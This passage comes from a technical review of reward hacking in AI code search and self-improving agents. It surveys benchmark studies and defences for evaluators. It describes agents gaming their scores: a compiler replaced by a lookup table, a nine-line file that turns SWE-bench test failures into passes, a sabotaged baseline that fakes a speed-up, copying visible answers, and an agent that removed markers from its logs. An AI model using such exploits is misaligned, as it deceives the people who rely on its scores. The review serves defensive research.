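where D, the chi-squared divergence, measures how far the optimised behaviour has moved from the base. For the best of N independent candidates, D is (N − 1)²/(2N − 1). In the earlier example with normal errors, r is 0.71. With 10 candidates the guaranteed improvement is 0.11, and the actual one is 1.09. With 1,000 candidates the formula guarantees only that the loss won't exceed about 18 standard deviations, although the true value in fact improves by 2.29. Correlation on ordinary programs therefore gives some assurance for a light search and almost none for a heavy one. The gap between 2.29 and −18 depends on what the errors look like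 among extreme candidates, which a correlation measured on ordinary ones can't reveal.

### When the score is the goal

Some goals can be fully expressed in symbols, and a computer can check them exactly. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that any objective used to train an AI system is at best a proxy for the true goal, but this is too strong as a claim about every written objective.

In the cap set problem from FunSearch, the written objective matches what was meant. The goal is a large set of points with no three in a line, and the score is the number of points in the set. Under the problem's definition of a line, any two points determine exactly one third point in line with them. A set of 512 points has 130,816 pairs, and a computer can quickly check that none of these third points belongs to the set. A candidate can score 513 only if it is a valid set of 513 points, which is exactly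 what the mathematicians want. Likewise, a computer can check a method for multiplying matrices by expanding its products as algebra and comparing every coefficient with the definition. If the coefficients match, the method works for all matrices, however the search found it.

The check has to be exact and complete. AlphaEvolve's tests checked positivity only at separate points, leaving the gaps between them unchecked, and a test that compares rounded decimals could accept an identity that is only nearly true. A cap set evaluator that counts the entries in a list also has to reject repeated points, or a candidate might raise its score by listing the same point twice.

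Formal proof makes an exact check possible for programs that must work on infinitely many inputs. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if each step follows from the rules of logic, so a search can't pass by doing well on the tested inputs alone. But the statement being proved can still leave out part of what was meant. "For every list, the output is in order" is true of a function that always returns an empty list, and a search could find a valid proof of it. Adding that the output must contain each number as often as the input does closes this gap for plain numbers. A team that sorts customer records by date may also want records with the same date to stay in their original order, but the proof guarantees this only if the statement includes it.

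In many tasks, part of the objective can be checked exactly and the rest can only be approximated. STOKE, for example, can prove that new machine code is equivalent to the original, but it only estimates the code's speed during the search. If the prover is sound and the original program does what its users want, the search can still exploit errors in the speed estimate, but it can't gain from code that returns wrong answers.

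### When the search can't reach the flaw

An imperfect score may also be safe because no available candidate can exploit it. For example, testing only whether the output is in order is enough in the sorting design where evolved code only chooses which numbers to swap. The flaw in that test would matter again if the search could rewrite the whole routine.

Exploits can also be too rare to find. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that picking the best of several samples can only return something the model would have produced anyway, so the chance of finding a rare exploit depends on its probability and the number of draws. If one sample in a million contains the exploit, 1,000 draws will find it about 0.1% of the time. A million draws, about as many as a full FunSearch experiment uses, will find it about 63% of the time. Errors with only slightly heavy tails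 can also take many draws to have an effect. In theory they eventually bring the winner's true value back to the average, but in one of Gui and colleagues' simulations that value was still rising at 512 candidates, the largest number they tried.

Evolution weakens this protection because it can assemble an exploit in steps. Suppose an exploit needs two edits, each with a one in 1,000 chance of appearing in a draw, and the first already raises the score. Independent sampling needs about a million draws on average to produce both edits together, while a search that keeps the first edit needs about 2,000. If the first edit alone lowers the score, a search that keeps only its best candidate loses this advantage.

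More capable models find rare exploits more often. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers the extreme case, in which agents find the best possible strategy for a fixed objective that depends only on outcomes. In one example, a coding agent maintains an energy grid's software and is scored on outages and periodic simulation tests. An agent that acts at random is unlikely to do much harm, since it would struggle even to get a change accepted, but an extremely capable one could find high-scoring strategies that its designers never imagined.

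Marklund and colleagues prove that avoiding catastrophe would require designers to supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want, assuming that nearly all outcomes are far worse than the present and that the agent can bring about whichever outcome scores highest. Those assumptions don't fit a search for a sorting routine in a sealed test environment, though they may fit a superintelligent agent in charge of a power grid. They also prove that limiting the agent's capability by the right amount both avoids catastrophe and produces valuable results, so even in their model an imperfect objective can be useful if the search isn't too strong.

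## How large the gap is and how it grows with search

To find out how much of a search's gain is real, researchers have to compare two scores for each finished program, one used during the search and one from a held-out test that the search never uses. Several studies published in 2026 make this comparison for coding agents. Most of these agents revise one program or a small tree of programs instead of breeding a large population, but many of them, like evolutionary search, build on whatever scores best.

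### Gains on the visible score alone

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, an ICLR 2026 workshop paper, covers two kinds of task. The same team at Weco AI reprints it in *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up study.

| | KernelBench | ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 43 GPU kernels | 10 problems such as scheduling and packing |
| Score the agent sees | Speed-up of the kernel on its own | Result on a limited set of cases |
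| Held-out score | Training speed of a whole model that uses the kernel | Result on the full hidden set of cases |
| Visible gain without a held-out gain | 73.8% | 46.8% |

The team ran three models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5) for 100 steps per task, three times in each of five configurations. Four of the configurations asked the model to criticise its own search. In the fifth, plain configuration, the rates were 78.5% and 44.1%.

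The study counts every visible gain without a held-out gain as reward hacking. Some of these cases are clearly exploits, such as a kernel that switches off the gradients a model needs for training. But the count can also include sound kernels. Suppose a kernel takes 2% of training time and an edit makes it 1.5 times as fast. Overall training speeds up by only 0.7%. If the measured speed-up has a standard error of 1%, about one in four such kernels will show no measured gain.

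On ALE-Bench, the study equates hacking with overfitting to the visible cases. Overfitting fits the broad definition of an exploit, but it differs in practice from a loophole in the evaluator because adding test cases reduces overfitting and doesn't close the loophole. The 46.8% is therefore good evidence that gains on the visible cases often fail to carry over to other cases, but weak evidence that agents attack their evaluators.

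### Larger tasks

SpecBench contains 30 programming tasks, from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agent gets a written specification and a set of visible tests, each of which checks one feature. The hidden tests combine those features. For a database, the visible tests check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, and a hidden test might require all three in one query. The measure is

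gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

Nearly every agent passed almost all the visible tests, but the gap grew with the size of the task. The gap's 90th percentile, the level that one run in ten exceeds, rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. That trend adds about 50 points between the JSON parser and the operating-system kernel. Individual tasks vary widely around the trend, and length explains only 21% of the variation.

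Unfinished work would also produce a gap, although Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as reward hacking because the hidden tests add no new requirements. Suppose every feature works alone, and any two features work together with a probability of 95%. A test that combines five features involves ten pairs, so the program passes it about 60% of the time (0.95 to the tenth power). That makes a gap of about 40 points without any reward hacking, and larger systems have more pairs that can fail.

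The team's inspection of the programs supports this reading. Deliberate exploits were rare, and the most common failure was features that worked separately but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones.

Zhao and colleagues also tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision and with a different test suite. It passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones, although nobody had optimised it for either. Most of its failures were on invalid programs it should have rejected, such as one that calls a function with too many arguments. Its developers had tested it only on valid programs. A 14.5-point gap can therefore come from a requirement that nobody tested.

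Adding combined features to the visible tests cut the gap from 35 points to 9 on one database task, raised it by 25 points on the C compiler task, and barely changed it on several others. Zhao and colleagues suggest that extra tests help when an agent could do the work but had no reason to, and can widen the gap when the work is too hard for it.

### Longer searches

In the workshop study, the gap on KernelBench rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. These figures appear in the abstract as the percentage of reward hacking, and in the results section as the share of tasks with a visible success minus the share with a real one.

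That difference can widen while real results improve. Suppose that after 10 steps, 40 of 100 kernels are faster in isolation and 14 are faster in full training, and that after 100 steps the numbers are 80 and 22. Eight more kernels are now faster in full training, but the gap has grown from 26 points to 58. The visible score has also become a worse guide to real gains, because the share of kernels faster in isolation that are also faster in full training has dropped from 35% to about 28%.

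SpecBench reports less uniform results for longer searches. The typical gap never disappeared, and it grew in the later steps for OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. It stayed flatter under a strategy that revises a single program and keeps the best version so far. But Codex had its largest average gap under this strategy, and no strategy was best for every agent.

In one SpecBench run, the search replaced a genuine C compiler with a lookup table because the table scored higher on the visible tests. Codex had written the 7,900-line compiler, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It later compiled the visible test programs with an existing compiler and recorded their output in a 2,900-line lookup table. This new "compiler" recognised each visible test program and reproduced the stored output, so it passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

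A long search can also reduce hacking if it selects on something the agents can't see. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system that rewrites the code of an agent that optimises programs. Each new agent works from visible scores, but AIDE² keeps it only if its finished programs do better on held-out data. In a run of 100 agents, including the first, AIDE² accepted seven changes. The researchers then measured hacking on kernel tasks, which had played no part in the selection. The share of results that counted as hacking fell from 55% to 32% over the run, compared with 39% for an agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years. This is only one run, but it suggests that the rise on KernelBench comes from selecting on the visible score, not from the number of steps.

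The workshop study also tested self-critique, in which the model reviewed its search history and judged whether it was exploiting the benchmark. It did this at random steps, or whenever the visible score reached a new best. Later prompts included any warning, but the evaluation stayed the same. The table gives the share of runs that improved the visible score but not the held-out score.

| When the model reviews its search | KernelBench | ALE-Bench |
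|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After 10% of steps | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Reviewing after each new best solution gave the lowest rate on KernelBench and the highest on ALE-Bench, though the ALE-Bench column covers only ten problems. Reviewing 15% of steps helped while reviewing 10% or 20% did not, for no obvious reason, so a team would be unwise to copy that setting.

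### Stronger models

On SpecBench, models with higher scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had smaller gaps. They passed about the same share of visible tests as weaker models, but more of the hidden tests.

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing the Public Score*, found nearly the opposite. Their benchmark, AgentPressureBench, has 34 machine-learning tasks. The agent's working folder contains the correct answers to the visible evaluation, and a second evaluation stays hidden. After each of up to 30 rounds, a simulated user reports the visible score and demands a better one. The researchers ran 13 models three times on every task, for a total of 1,326 runs. GPT-5.4 then judged whether the code used the visible answers as a shortcut, for example by copying them into the predictions. On a sample of rounds, its verdict matched the human judges' majority verdict 92.1% of the time,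 and most of its errors were missed exploits.

It flagged 403 runs, or 30%, including at least one on every task. (The paper's conclusion gives 462, but 403 fits the rates reported for each family of models.) Models that did better on the hidden evaluations tended to exploit the visible one more often. The rank correlation between the two was 0.77 after five rounds and 0.72 after all 30, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

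The two benchmarks probably disagree because they measure different things. SpecBench's gap comes mostly from incomplete work, which is less common with stronger models. AgentPressureBench counts one shortcut, which requires an agent to find the answers and write working code that uses them. A stronger model could therefore leave fewer features half-built and still take the shortcut more often.

Model strength is also hard to separate from how each company trains its models. GPT models exploited the score in 61.0% of runs and Claude models in 27.3%, while the Llama models and DeepSeek R1 rarely did. With only 13 models, differences between model families could account for much of the correlation. The workshop study shows no clear order among its three models either. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest hacking rate on KernelBench, at 84.0%, and the lowest on ALE-Bench, at 33.3%.

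The user's wording mattered too. In a smaller experiment with four models and three tasks, Chen and colleagues replaced mild requests with insistent ones such as "This still is not enough!!!" The first exploit then came in round 4 on average instead of round 20, and results on the hidden evaluation got worse. When the user swore at the agents, the first exploit came in round 12, but results on the hidden evaluation were the worst.

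An explicit ban on using the answers cut the number of runs with an exploit from 12 out of 12 to 1 out of 12. Such a ban would protect a single run better than a large search. If each of 50 independent runs still had a 1 in 12 chance of an exploit, the chance of at least one would be about 99%, and a search that ranked the results by visible score would probably pick it.

### Wrong patches that pass SWE-bench Verified

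*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured how often the tests in SWE-bench Verified accept a wrong repair. SICA and other self-improving agents use these tests for scoring. For each task in a sample, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote deliberately incorrect patches, and the benchmark's own software tested them. If all the patches failed, the model received the error logs and tried again, for up to three rounds. Wrong patches passed on 14 of 49 tasks (29%), including nine tasks in the first round.

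A stronger attacker might break more tasks, so for this sample 29% is a minimum. The sample covers only two of the benchmark's 12 software projects, so 29% isn't a reliable estimate for the whole benchmark.

Rajan then compared the public results of 134 submissions to the benchmark on the two groups of tasks. Among tasks that human developers had rated equally difficult, the pass rate was 14.14 percentage points higher where a wrong patch could pass. Without the adjustment for difficulty, the difference was 25.64 points. If a wrong patch could pass on 29% of all tasks, and wrong patches accounted for all 14.14 points, a submission's overall score would be about 4 points too high.

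The published confidence interval, from 11.80 to 16.48 points, looks too narrow because it treats the 134 submissions as independent evidence, although they all attempted the same 49 tasks. Suppose pass rates vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 35 points. Two random groups of 14 and 35 tasks would then typically differ by about 11 points, even if weak tests had no effect. The weak tasks might also be easier in ways that the developers' ratings miss. The audit shows that wrong code can pass, but the size of the inflation remains quite uncertain.

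### Scores that mislead about descendants

A benchmark score can be accurate and still be a poor guide to an agent's successors, which is the mismatch that the Huxley-Gödel Machine is designed to correct. Wang and colleagues define an agent's "clade-metaproductivity" as the expected performance of the best agent that will eventually come from its line. (A clade, in biology, is an ancestor with all its descendants.) Nobody can observe this in advance, so their system estimates it from the results so far:

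estimate = tasks solved by the agent and its descendants / tasks attempted by them

Suppose agent A solved 12 of 20 tasks, and its two children solved 8 and 7. Agent B solved 9, and its children solved 13 and 14. A's own score is higher (60% to 45%), but B is the more promising parent because B and its children together solved 36 of 60, compared with 27 of 60 for A and its children.

The system sometimes expands an agent other than the leader. For each agent, it draws a random number from a beta distribution, a bell-like curve centred near the agent's estimate, and it expands the agent with the highest draw. The curve narrows as results accumulate. Early in a run, the system would choose B over A about 95% of the time. Later it narrows the curves further, so it chooses the leader more often.

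The correlations given earlier for this estimate, 0.778 and 0.626, give more weight to heavily tested agents. When every agent counts equally, the estimate's correlation on SWE-bench Verified is 0.512, slightly higher than 0.444 for SICA's rule and 0.406 for the Darwin Gödel Machine's. On the Polyglot problems it is 0.873, much higher than 0.274 for SICA's rule and 0.357 for the Darwin Gödel Machine's.

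| After 800 task evaluations | SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | Processor hours | Polyglot | Processor hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

The lead on SWE-bench Verified is two tasks out of 60. The savings in processor time are much larger, but they come partly from running evaluations in parallel and stopping weak agents' evaluations early, so they don't measure the quality of the estimate alone.

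Some of the improvement carried over to new tasks. In a longer run on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, which were also used for selection, the success rate rose 8.2 points, from 53.2% to 61.4%. On the 207 tasks in a related benchmark that don't overlap with those 500, the final agent solved 40.1%, 5.3 points more than the starting agent's 34.8%.

In *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, an independent comparison from October 2026, Darzi, Balija and He found smaller differences between selection rules. They ran each rule 12 times in four settings and tested the final agents on held-out problems. The Huxley-Gödel rule beat one that favours edits to high-scoring parents by 0.9 to 3.6 points. Both rules had the same number of task evaluations, but the parent-score rule used most of its evaluations to fit a predictor, so it tried only 24 new agents while the Huxley-Gödel rule tried 144 or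 176. The better result may therefore be due as much to the extra candidates as to the measure.

The estimate also doesn't distinguish between new agents that have no results yet. Darzi and colleagues therefore predict an edit's value from its text and its parent's score before running it. Their method matched or beat the Huxley-Gödel rule in all four settings, by at most 2.7 points. They give a confidence interval for that comparison in only one setting, and it includes zero.

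### Agents that write their own tests

Some self-improving agents also write the tests that decide which edits to keep. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) had language models write programs that play Atari games and tests for those programs, both of which the models could revise over ten rounds. The researchers use the term "verifier-deployment gap" for the difference between an agent's own test results and its performance in a hidden evaluation.

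Seven models each wrote programs to play five games. All 35 final programs scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on the models' own tests, but in the hidden evaluation 15 of them played worse than a program that presses buttons at random. Six of those 15 programs played Pong, where they could be only slightly worse than random because random play scores −20.7 and the lowest possible score is −21. The hidden evaluation also changed the conditions, for example by sometimes repeating the previous button press, and the models had no way of knowing this. Part of the gap therefore comes from unfamiliar conditions rather than poor tests.

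Weaker models tended to find a strategy that worked and then overwrite it, while their tests kept passing. Stronger models lost less of what they had found, but their tests were no more reliable. GPT-5.5's programs passed all of its own tests in all five games, although they scored 0 in Seaquest and −21 in Pong.

Stricter rules for the agents' tests didn't solve the problem. In the game Breakout, the researchers tried allowing only changes that made the tests harder, and separately required each program to beat a trivial one. Under either rule, four of six models ended up with worse programs than with no rule. Guo and colleagues also derive a general limit for any check that relies only on what the agent can see:

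share of good edits rejected + share of bad edits accepted ≥ 1 − D

D measures how much the visible evidence differs between good and bad edits, from 0 (identical) to 1 (always distinguishable). If D is 0.2, at least one of the two error rates must be 40% or more, however carefully the agent examines the evidence.

The researchers then added a hidden audit, which compares each new program with the current one and tells the agent only whether the new one passed. If the new program is clearly worse, the system restores the previous version. This improved the average Breakout score of all six models, in one case from 7.9 to 30.0. In a pilot with four models and an equal number of proposals, being able to restore the previous version mattered more than who wrote the tests. The average score was 7.7 without any check, 13.9 when the agent's own tests decided whether to restore the previous version,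 and 15.4 with the hidden audit.

The audit is also a proxy. In one run, an accepted edit raised the audit score from 12.7 to 14.2 while performance in the hidden evaluation fell from 17.6 to 13.8. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) adds that reusing the same hidden audit for many proposals needs a separate argument that its results stay valid. The audit also tolerates small losses, which can add up. With a tolerance of 5%, ten accepted edits in a row could cut the audit score by 40%.

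## Repairing the formula and protecting the evaluator

The earliest defence is to limit which code the search can change. In AlphaEvolve and similar systems, the user marks the code that may evolve, and the rest should stay fixed. Google Cloud recommends checking this by comparing the unmarked code with the original. OpenEvolve did not make this comparison in the long CacheCraft run, where the faulty edit was in a function marked as off limits.

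Google Cloud also suggests scanning each candidate before running it and rejecting any that use certain Python commands, such as those that access the operating system or inspect other parts of the running program. This blocks the simplest ways of tampering with an evaluator, but it misses exploits written in ordinary code, such as the faulty merge sort, and rejects legitimate programs that use a forbidden command.

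Small edits are safer than rewrites of a whole file. Full rewrites made it possible for the search to delete the memory limit and to produce the copying plan that left out some of the data. Cheng and colleagues therefore recommend starting with small edits and allowing full rewrites only when the search needs more varied programs. Before starting, the team should remove any code from the file that doesn't need to evolve.

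Such limits can also rule out honest improvements. Jin, Hendryx and Nath (2025), in *Progress over Points*, evolved a script that trains a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible. Their system ranks candidates by

score = average time per training step × validation loss

where lower is better, and validation loss measures the model's prediction errors on text it wasn't trained on. A candidate that redefined the loss function to return half the true value would halve its score. The evaluator therefore replaces every candidate's loss function with its own, and it also fixes the training and validation data. The search still cut the training time from 175.2 to 172.7 seconds.

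However, the replacement also discards any legitimate improvement to the loss function, such as a faster way to compute the same number. Jin and colleagues accept this limitation and suggest that future versions could check whether a new loss function is equivalent to the old one. A less strict rule would require the original loss function only for the final measurement and let candidates train with any loss. This works only if candidates can't alter the measurement code.

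### Keeping the scoring code out of reach

Atinafu and Cohen (2026), in *RewardHackingAgents*, tested two protections on agents that train machine-learning models. One scores each model with a clean copy of the evaluation code, stored outside the agent's folder. The other blocks access to the test data during training. A scripted attacker tried to alter the evaluator and to read the test data, with the same result in all 120 runs of each set-up with each of two language models:

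| Protection | Altering the evaluator | Reading the test data |
|---|---|---|
| None | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Clean scoring code | Fails | Succeeds |
| Test data blocked | Succeeds | Fails |
| Both | Fails | Fails |

The researchers also ran ordinary agents, instructed only to improve the score. These agents tried to change the evaluation in half of their runs and never read the test data. With clean scoring code, none of the changes affected the result. The rate of exactly one half may not generalize to other agents. Each language model ran equally often under two agent designs, so one design may have changed the evaluator every time and the other never. Both models were also small and old by 2026 standards.

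Using clean scoring code raised the median running time by 25% to 31% for these agents, although full protection added only about 2% when the agent made no changes. In a search with a fixed time budget, the larger increase would mean 20% to 24% fewer candidates.

A clean copy of the tests isn't enough if the candidate can alter their results. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found this flaw in SWE-bench, which restores its own test files before scoring but keeps any new files the agent has added. The test software automatically loads files with a certain name, so a nine-line file with that name can turn every recorded failure into a pass.

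*Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents keep extending their own programs, uses stricter separation. Its grader rebuilds each program from source and runs it under an account that can neither read the expected outputs nor write the score. It also shuts down all the agent's processes before computing the score.

Separation doesn't help if the tests are weak or predictable. Ofria's digital organisms evolved to recognise test inputs that never changed. Fresh random inputs prevent this, but they make scores harder to compare. Google Cloud instead recommends fixed seeds to defend against candidates that exploit the evaluator. A compromise is to draw a new secret seed each round and use it to test every new candidate and retest the parents.

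Google Cloud also recommends running each candidate twice on the same input and rejecting it if the outputs differ. This catches programs that guess at random, but it also rejects legitimate randomised algorithms unless the evaluator controls their seed. Another warning sign is a run that finishes within microseconds, because the program may have stored the answer. The faulty merge sort would pass both checks, since it always gives the same output and takes 0.02 seconds.

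### Held-out tests, model judges and human review

*EvilGenie* compares ways of catching exploits after an agent has finished. Coding agents worked on 154 hard contest problems in folders where they could read and edit the tests. The researchers held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, checked whether the agents had edited the test files, and had language models judge the finished code. People then reviewed the suspicious cases.

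Fourteen programs passed all the visible tests but failed a held-out one. Seven were exploits, three were shortcuts that worked only for some inputs, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three more shortcuts passed every test, including the held-out ones. On problems with clear instructions, the reviewers agreed every time the GPT-5 judge classified a program as honest despite a held-out failure. Held-out tests therefore added little to the judge's verdicts, although they are cheaper to run.

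On the clear problems, GPT-5 missed no known exploits and raised one false alarm in 290 programs. It missed two exploits and raised two false alarms in 18 programs for nine other problems, whose tests contradicted the instructions or rejected valid answers. These figures are based on only 12 exploits. People also checked only some of the programs that no detector had flagged, so the true number of misses may be higher.

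Overall, GPT-5 as a judge missed 16.7% of the exploits and wrongly flagged 1% of the other programs. At those rates, if 100 of 10,000 candidates were exploits, it would miss about 17 and wrongly flag about 99 legitimate programs. Those 17 could still rank at the top, because exploits often get the highest scores. Most teams can read the five highest-scoring programs, even though few could read all 10,000. Reading the code led researchers to discover the Darwin Gödel Machine agent that had removed the markers from its logs.

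Judges also make systematic mistakes. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) reports that judges often cleared an exploit because the user in the record had accepted the result, or because they dismissed the exploit as poor engineering. Judges that caught exploits usually quoted the suspicious code. Hiding the user's reaction from the judge and requiring the judge to cite specific lines may therefore help.

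A judge can also work during the search. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes Vesper, an evolutionary system in which a second agent reads each scored candidate and bars suspected exploits from becoming parents. The task was to place 26 non-overlapping circles in a unit square and maximize the sum of their radii. When GPT-5.2-Codex wrote the candidates, the second agent barred 7.8% of them. It barred none from the weaker GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, so checking only used up tokens that could have been used to generate more candidates. The weaker model's best score was 2.627 with checking and 2.636 without, although each figure comes from only two runs.

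Without the second agent, the stronger model's search recorded impossible scores above 10 billion. The circles' total area can't exceed 1, and for a given area the sum of the radii is largest when all the circles are equal, so the sum can't exceed √(26/π), or about 2.88. When Ishibashi and colleagues discarded every score above 3 after the run, the best remaining score was 2.63599, the same as with the second agent. A one-line limit in the evaluator could have rejected the impossible scores with almost no extra computation, but it would miss any exploit that produced a believable score.

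### Attacking the evaluator before the search does

A team can also have a language model look for exploits before the search starts. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated version with three roles. A hacker tries to get full marks without doing the task. If it succeeds, a fixer changes the evaluator to block the exploit. A solver then does the task honestly, and the system keeps the change only if the solver still passes. The hacker then attacks the new version.

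The hacker can read the evaluator's code, which helps it find exploits that are hard to guess. For example, slowing the baseline program raises the speed-up that KernelBench reports. One hacker located the baseline program in memory and made it do unnecessary calculations, which produced a reported speed-up of 93,862×. Agents that couldn't read the evaluator didn't find this exploit in 49 attempts at the same task.

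Zhong and colleagues used a fairly weak model, Gemini 3 Flash, as both hacker and fixer, and tested the results against stronger models that couldn't see the evaluator. The second benchmark, Terminal Bench, consists of tasks that an agent carries out on the command line.

| Benchmark and model | Successful attacks, before → after | Honest attempts accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| KernelBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% → 0% | 98% → 98% |
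| KernelBench, Claude Opus 4.7 | 61% → 0% | 90% → 92% |
| Terminal Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39% → 17% | 76% → 65% |

The evaluators for Terminal Bench became too strict. In one task, the agent had to debug a statistical model, and the fixer added tests that compared the model's calculations with a reference. The tests stopped agents from faking success but also rejected honest solutions that changed the model in other reasonable ways.

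For KernelBench, the researchers saved time by using a fixed reference solution as the solver. This solution never called the standard PyTorch function for loading custom kernels, so the loop didn't detect patches that blocked that function, and the final evaluator rejected every honest attempt. The researchers then made an extra repair by having the fixer relax those patches.

They applied the same relaxation to earlier versions, and the results show how strictness and fairness can conflict. After five rounds, the strict version stopped all of Gemini 3.1 Pro's unaided attacks but accepted none of its honest attempts. The relaxed version accepted 98% of the honest attempts but let through 61% of the attacks. From the eighth round on, the relaxed versions stopped every attack and still accepted 98% of the honest attempts.

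### What a zero shows

Each zero in the table comes from 49 attacks on the evaluator that KernelBench's basic tasks share. If every attack had a 6% chance of success, all 49 would fail about 5% of the time, so the true success rate could be several per cent. Forty-nine attacks would miss an exploit that works once in 1,000 attempts about 95% of the time, but a search with thousands of candidates would probably find it.

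Zhong and colleagues also had the models write the attacks only once, then scored the same programs against each version of the evaluator. The zeros show that those particular attacks stopped working, but not whether the same models could write new ones that work against the patched evaluator.

Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, tested this in October with an improved loop and newer models. On 53 hardened KernelBench tasks, no attacks by GPT-5.6-Sol or Claude Opus 5 succeeded, even when the models were given descriptions of known exploits. When they could read the evaluator's code, they succeeded in 63% and 81% of attempts, respectively. Much of the protection therefore depends on keeping the code hidden, which is difficult for a public benchmark and impossible when the model needs to read the evaluator to do its job.

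The next table shows how Opus 5's success rate changed on 102 Terminal Bench tasks. Before the first round, the system moved scoring to a separate environment that receives only the agent's output files.

| Stage | Attacks without hints | Attacks with hints | Attacks with evaluator code | Honest attempts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 95% | 99% | 93% |
| Separate scoring | 30% | 18% | 96% | 94% |
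| After 2 rounds | 18% | 11% | 77% | 93% |
| After 5 rounds | 13% | 7% | 73% | 92% |
| After 15 rounds | 12% | 5% | 63% | 91% |

Separate scoring accounted for most of the drop in the first two kinds of attack, but it hardly affected attackers who could read the evaluator. The repeated patches caused nearly all of the drop in those attackers' success rate, which was still falling after 15 rounds. The improved loop also replays known honest solutions against each patch, which helps explain why honest attempts suffered less than in the June study.

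### Whether patches add up

*The Verification Horizon* (2026) argues that reward hacking is an inevitable result of optimising an imperfect objective for long enough, "not a bug that can be patched". On this view, the search will eventually exploit each patched formula too. The paper cites Skalse and colleagues, but their theorem shows only that most imperfect objectives can be hacked, which doesn't mean that a given search will find a way.

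The opposing view is that successive patches make an evaluator harder to exploit. *Multi-step SWE* attacked its own graders, turned every successful attack into a permanent check, and tested each check against both the attack and the reference solutions. If an evaluator has a limited number of flaws that a search can reach, this process should eventually remove them.

One of Zeng and colleagues' tasks, a bug fix in the astronomy library Astropy, supports both views. The fixer gave the evaluator its own tests, and the hacker disabled the function they used to compare results. The fixer wrote a new function, which the hacker overwrote while the tests were running, so the fixer put the comparisons directly into the tests. In later attacks, the hacker faked answers, skipped tests or stopped the run early. Every patch created a new target, but after the last one Opus 5 failed in all three attacks,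 even though it could read the code. When the fixer instead made a single repair based on a batch of earlier attacks, Opus 5 succeeded all three times.

Patching works much better when the evaluator is already well designed. BenchJack, Wang and colleagues' auditing system, found exploits in ten popular benchmarks, and a coding agent then patched the benchmarks. Almost all the original exploits stopped working. But when BenchJack attacked again, the share of vulnerable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal Bench were still highly vulnerable. On the four better-designed benchmarks, three rounds of patching brought the share below 10%, and to zero on two of them.

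These results suggest that the benefits of patches accumulate when the flaw is in the evaluator's code and the candidate can't interfere with the scoring. Patches can't help when the evaluator can't observe what matters. For example, one Terminal Bench task asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, so that nobody can recover the data. From inside the test environment, the result looks the same as ordinary deletion. Patches to the evaluator also can't supply a goal that the formula leaves out.

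### Changing the objective

The most direct way to repair a formula is to add the missing check or term, as CacheCraft's developers did when they checked the number of positions. Cheng and colleagues also suggest penalising long programs, to make candidates less likely to store answers to the visible tests. This lowers the score of a large lookup table, but it favours a function that returns an empty list, which needs only one line. A new term can create a new exploit, and developers also have to choose its weight.

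Changing the weights helps when every term is accurate but the trade-offs between them are wrong. On SWE-bench alone, SICA's formula would have ranked its starting agent below one that quits immediately. Raising the score weight from 0.5 to above about 0.65, with the rest split equally between cost and time, reverses that order. Reweighting can't fix an exploit that does best on every term, such as the empty list.

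Stopping early limits how much the search can exploit a flawed formula. In the earlier example with a rare timing flaw, the expected winner was much better with 100 candidates than with 1,000. A team can't see the true value, but it can stop when held-out results level off while the search score keeps rising. Stopping early may end the search before it finds a real improvement, and it doesn't help if an exploit appears at the start, as the faulty merge sort did in round two.

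Another approach is to infer what people want instead of taking the formula literally. Cheng and colleagues found it hard to decide how much weight to give load balance relative to running time. They suggest that future systems could learn this from users' choices, much as the regression described earlier used experts' choices.

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the written formula itself as evidence of what its author wants. They assume that the author had certain situations in mind and wrote a formula that leads to good behaviour in them. A system can then use Bayes' rule to estimate the probability of each possible objective:

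P(objective | formula) ∝ P(formula | objective) × P(objective)

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains that the middle term is high if following the formula gives good results, judged by the objective, in the situations the formula's author considered. The last term is how plausible that objective was before anyone saw the formula.

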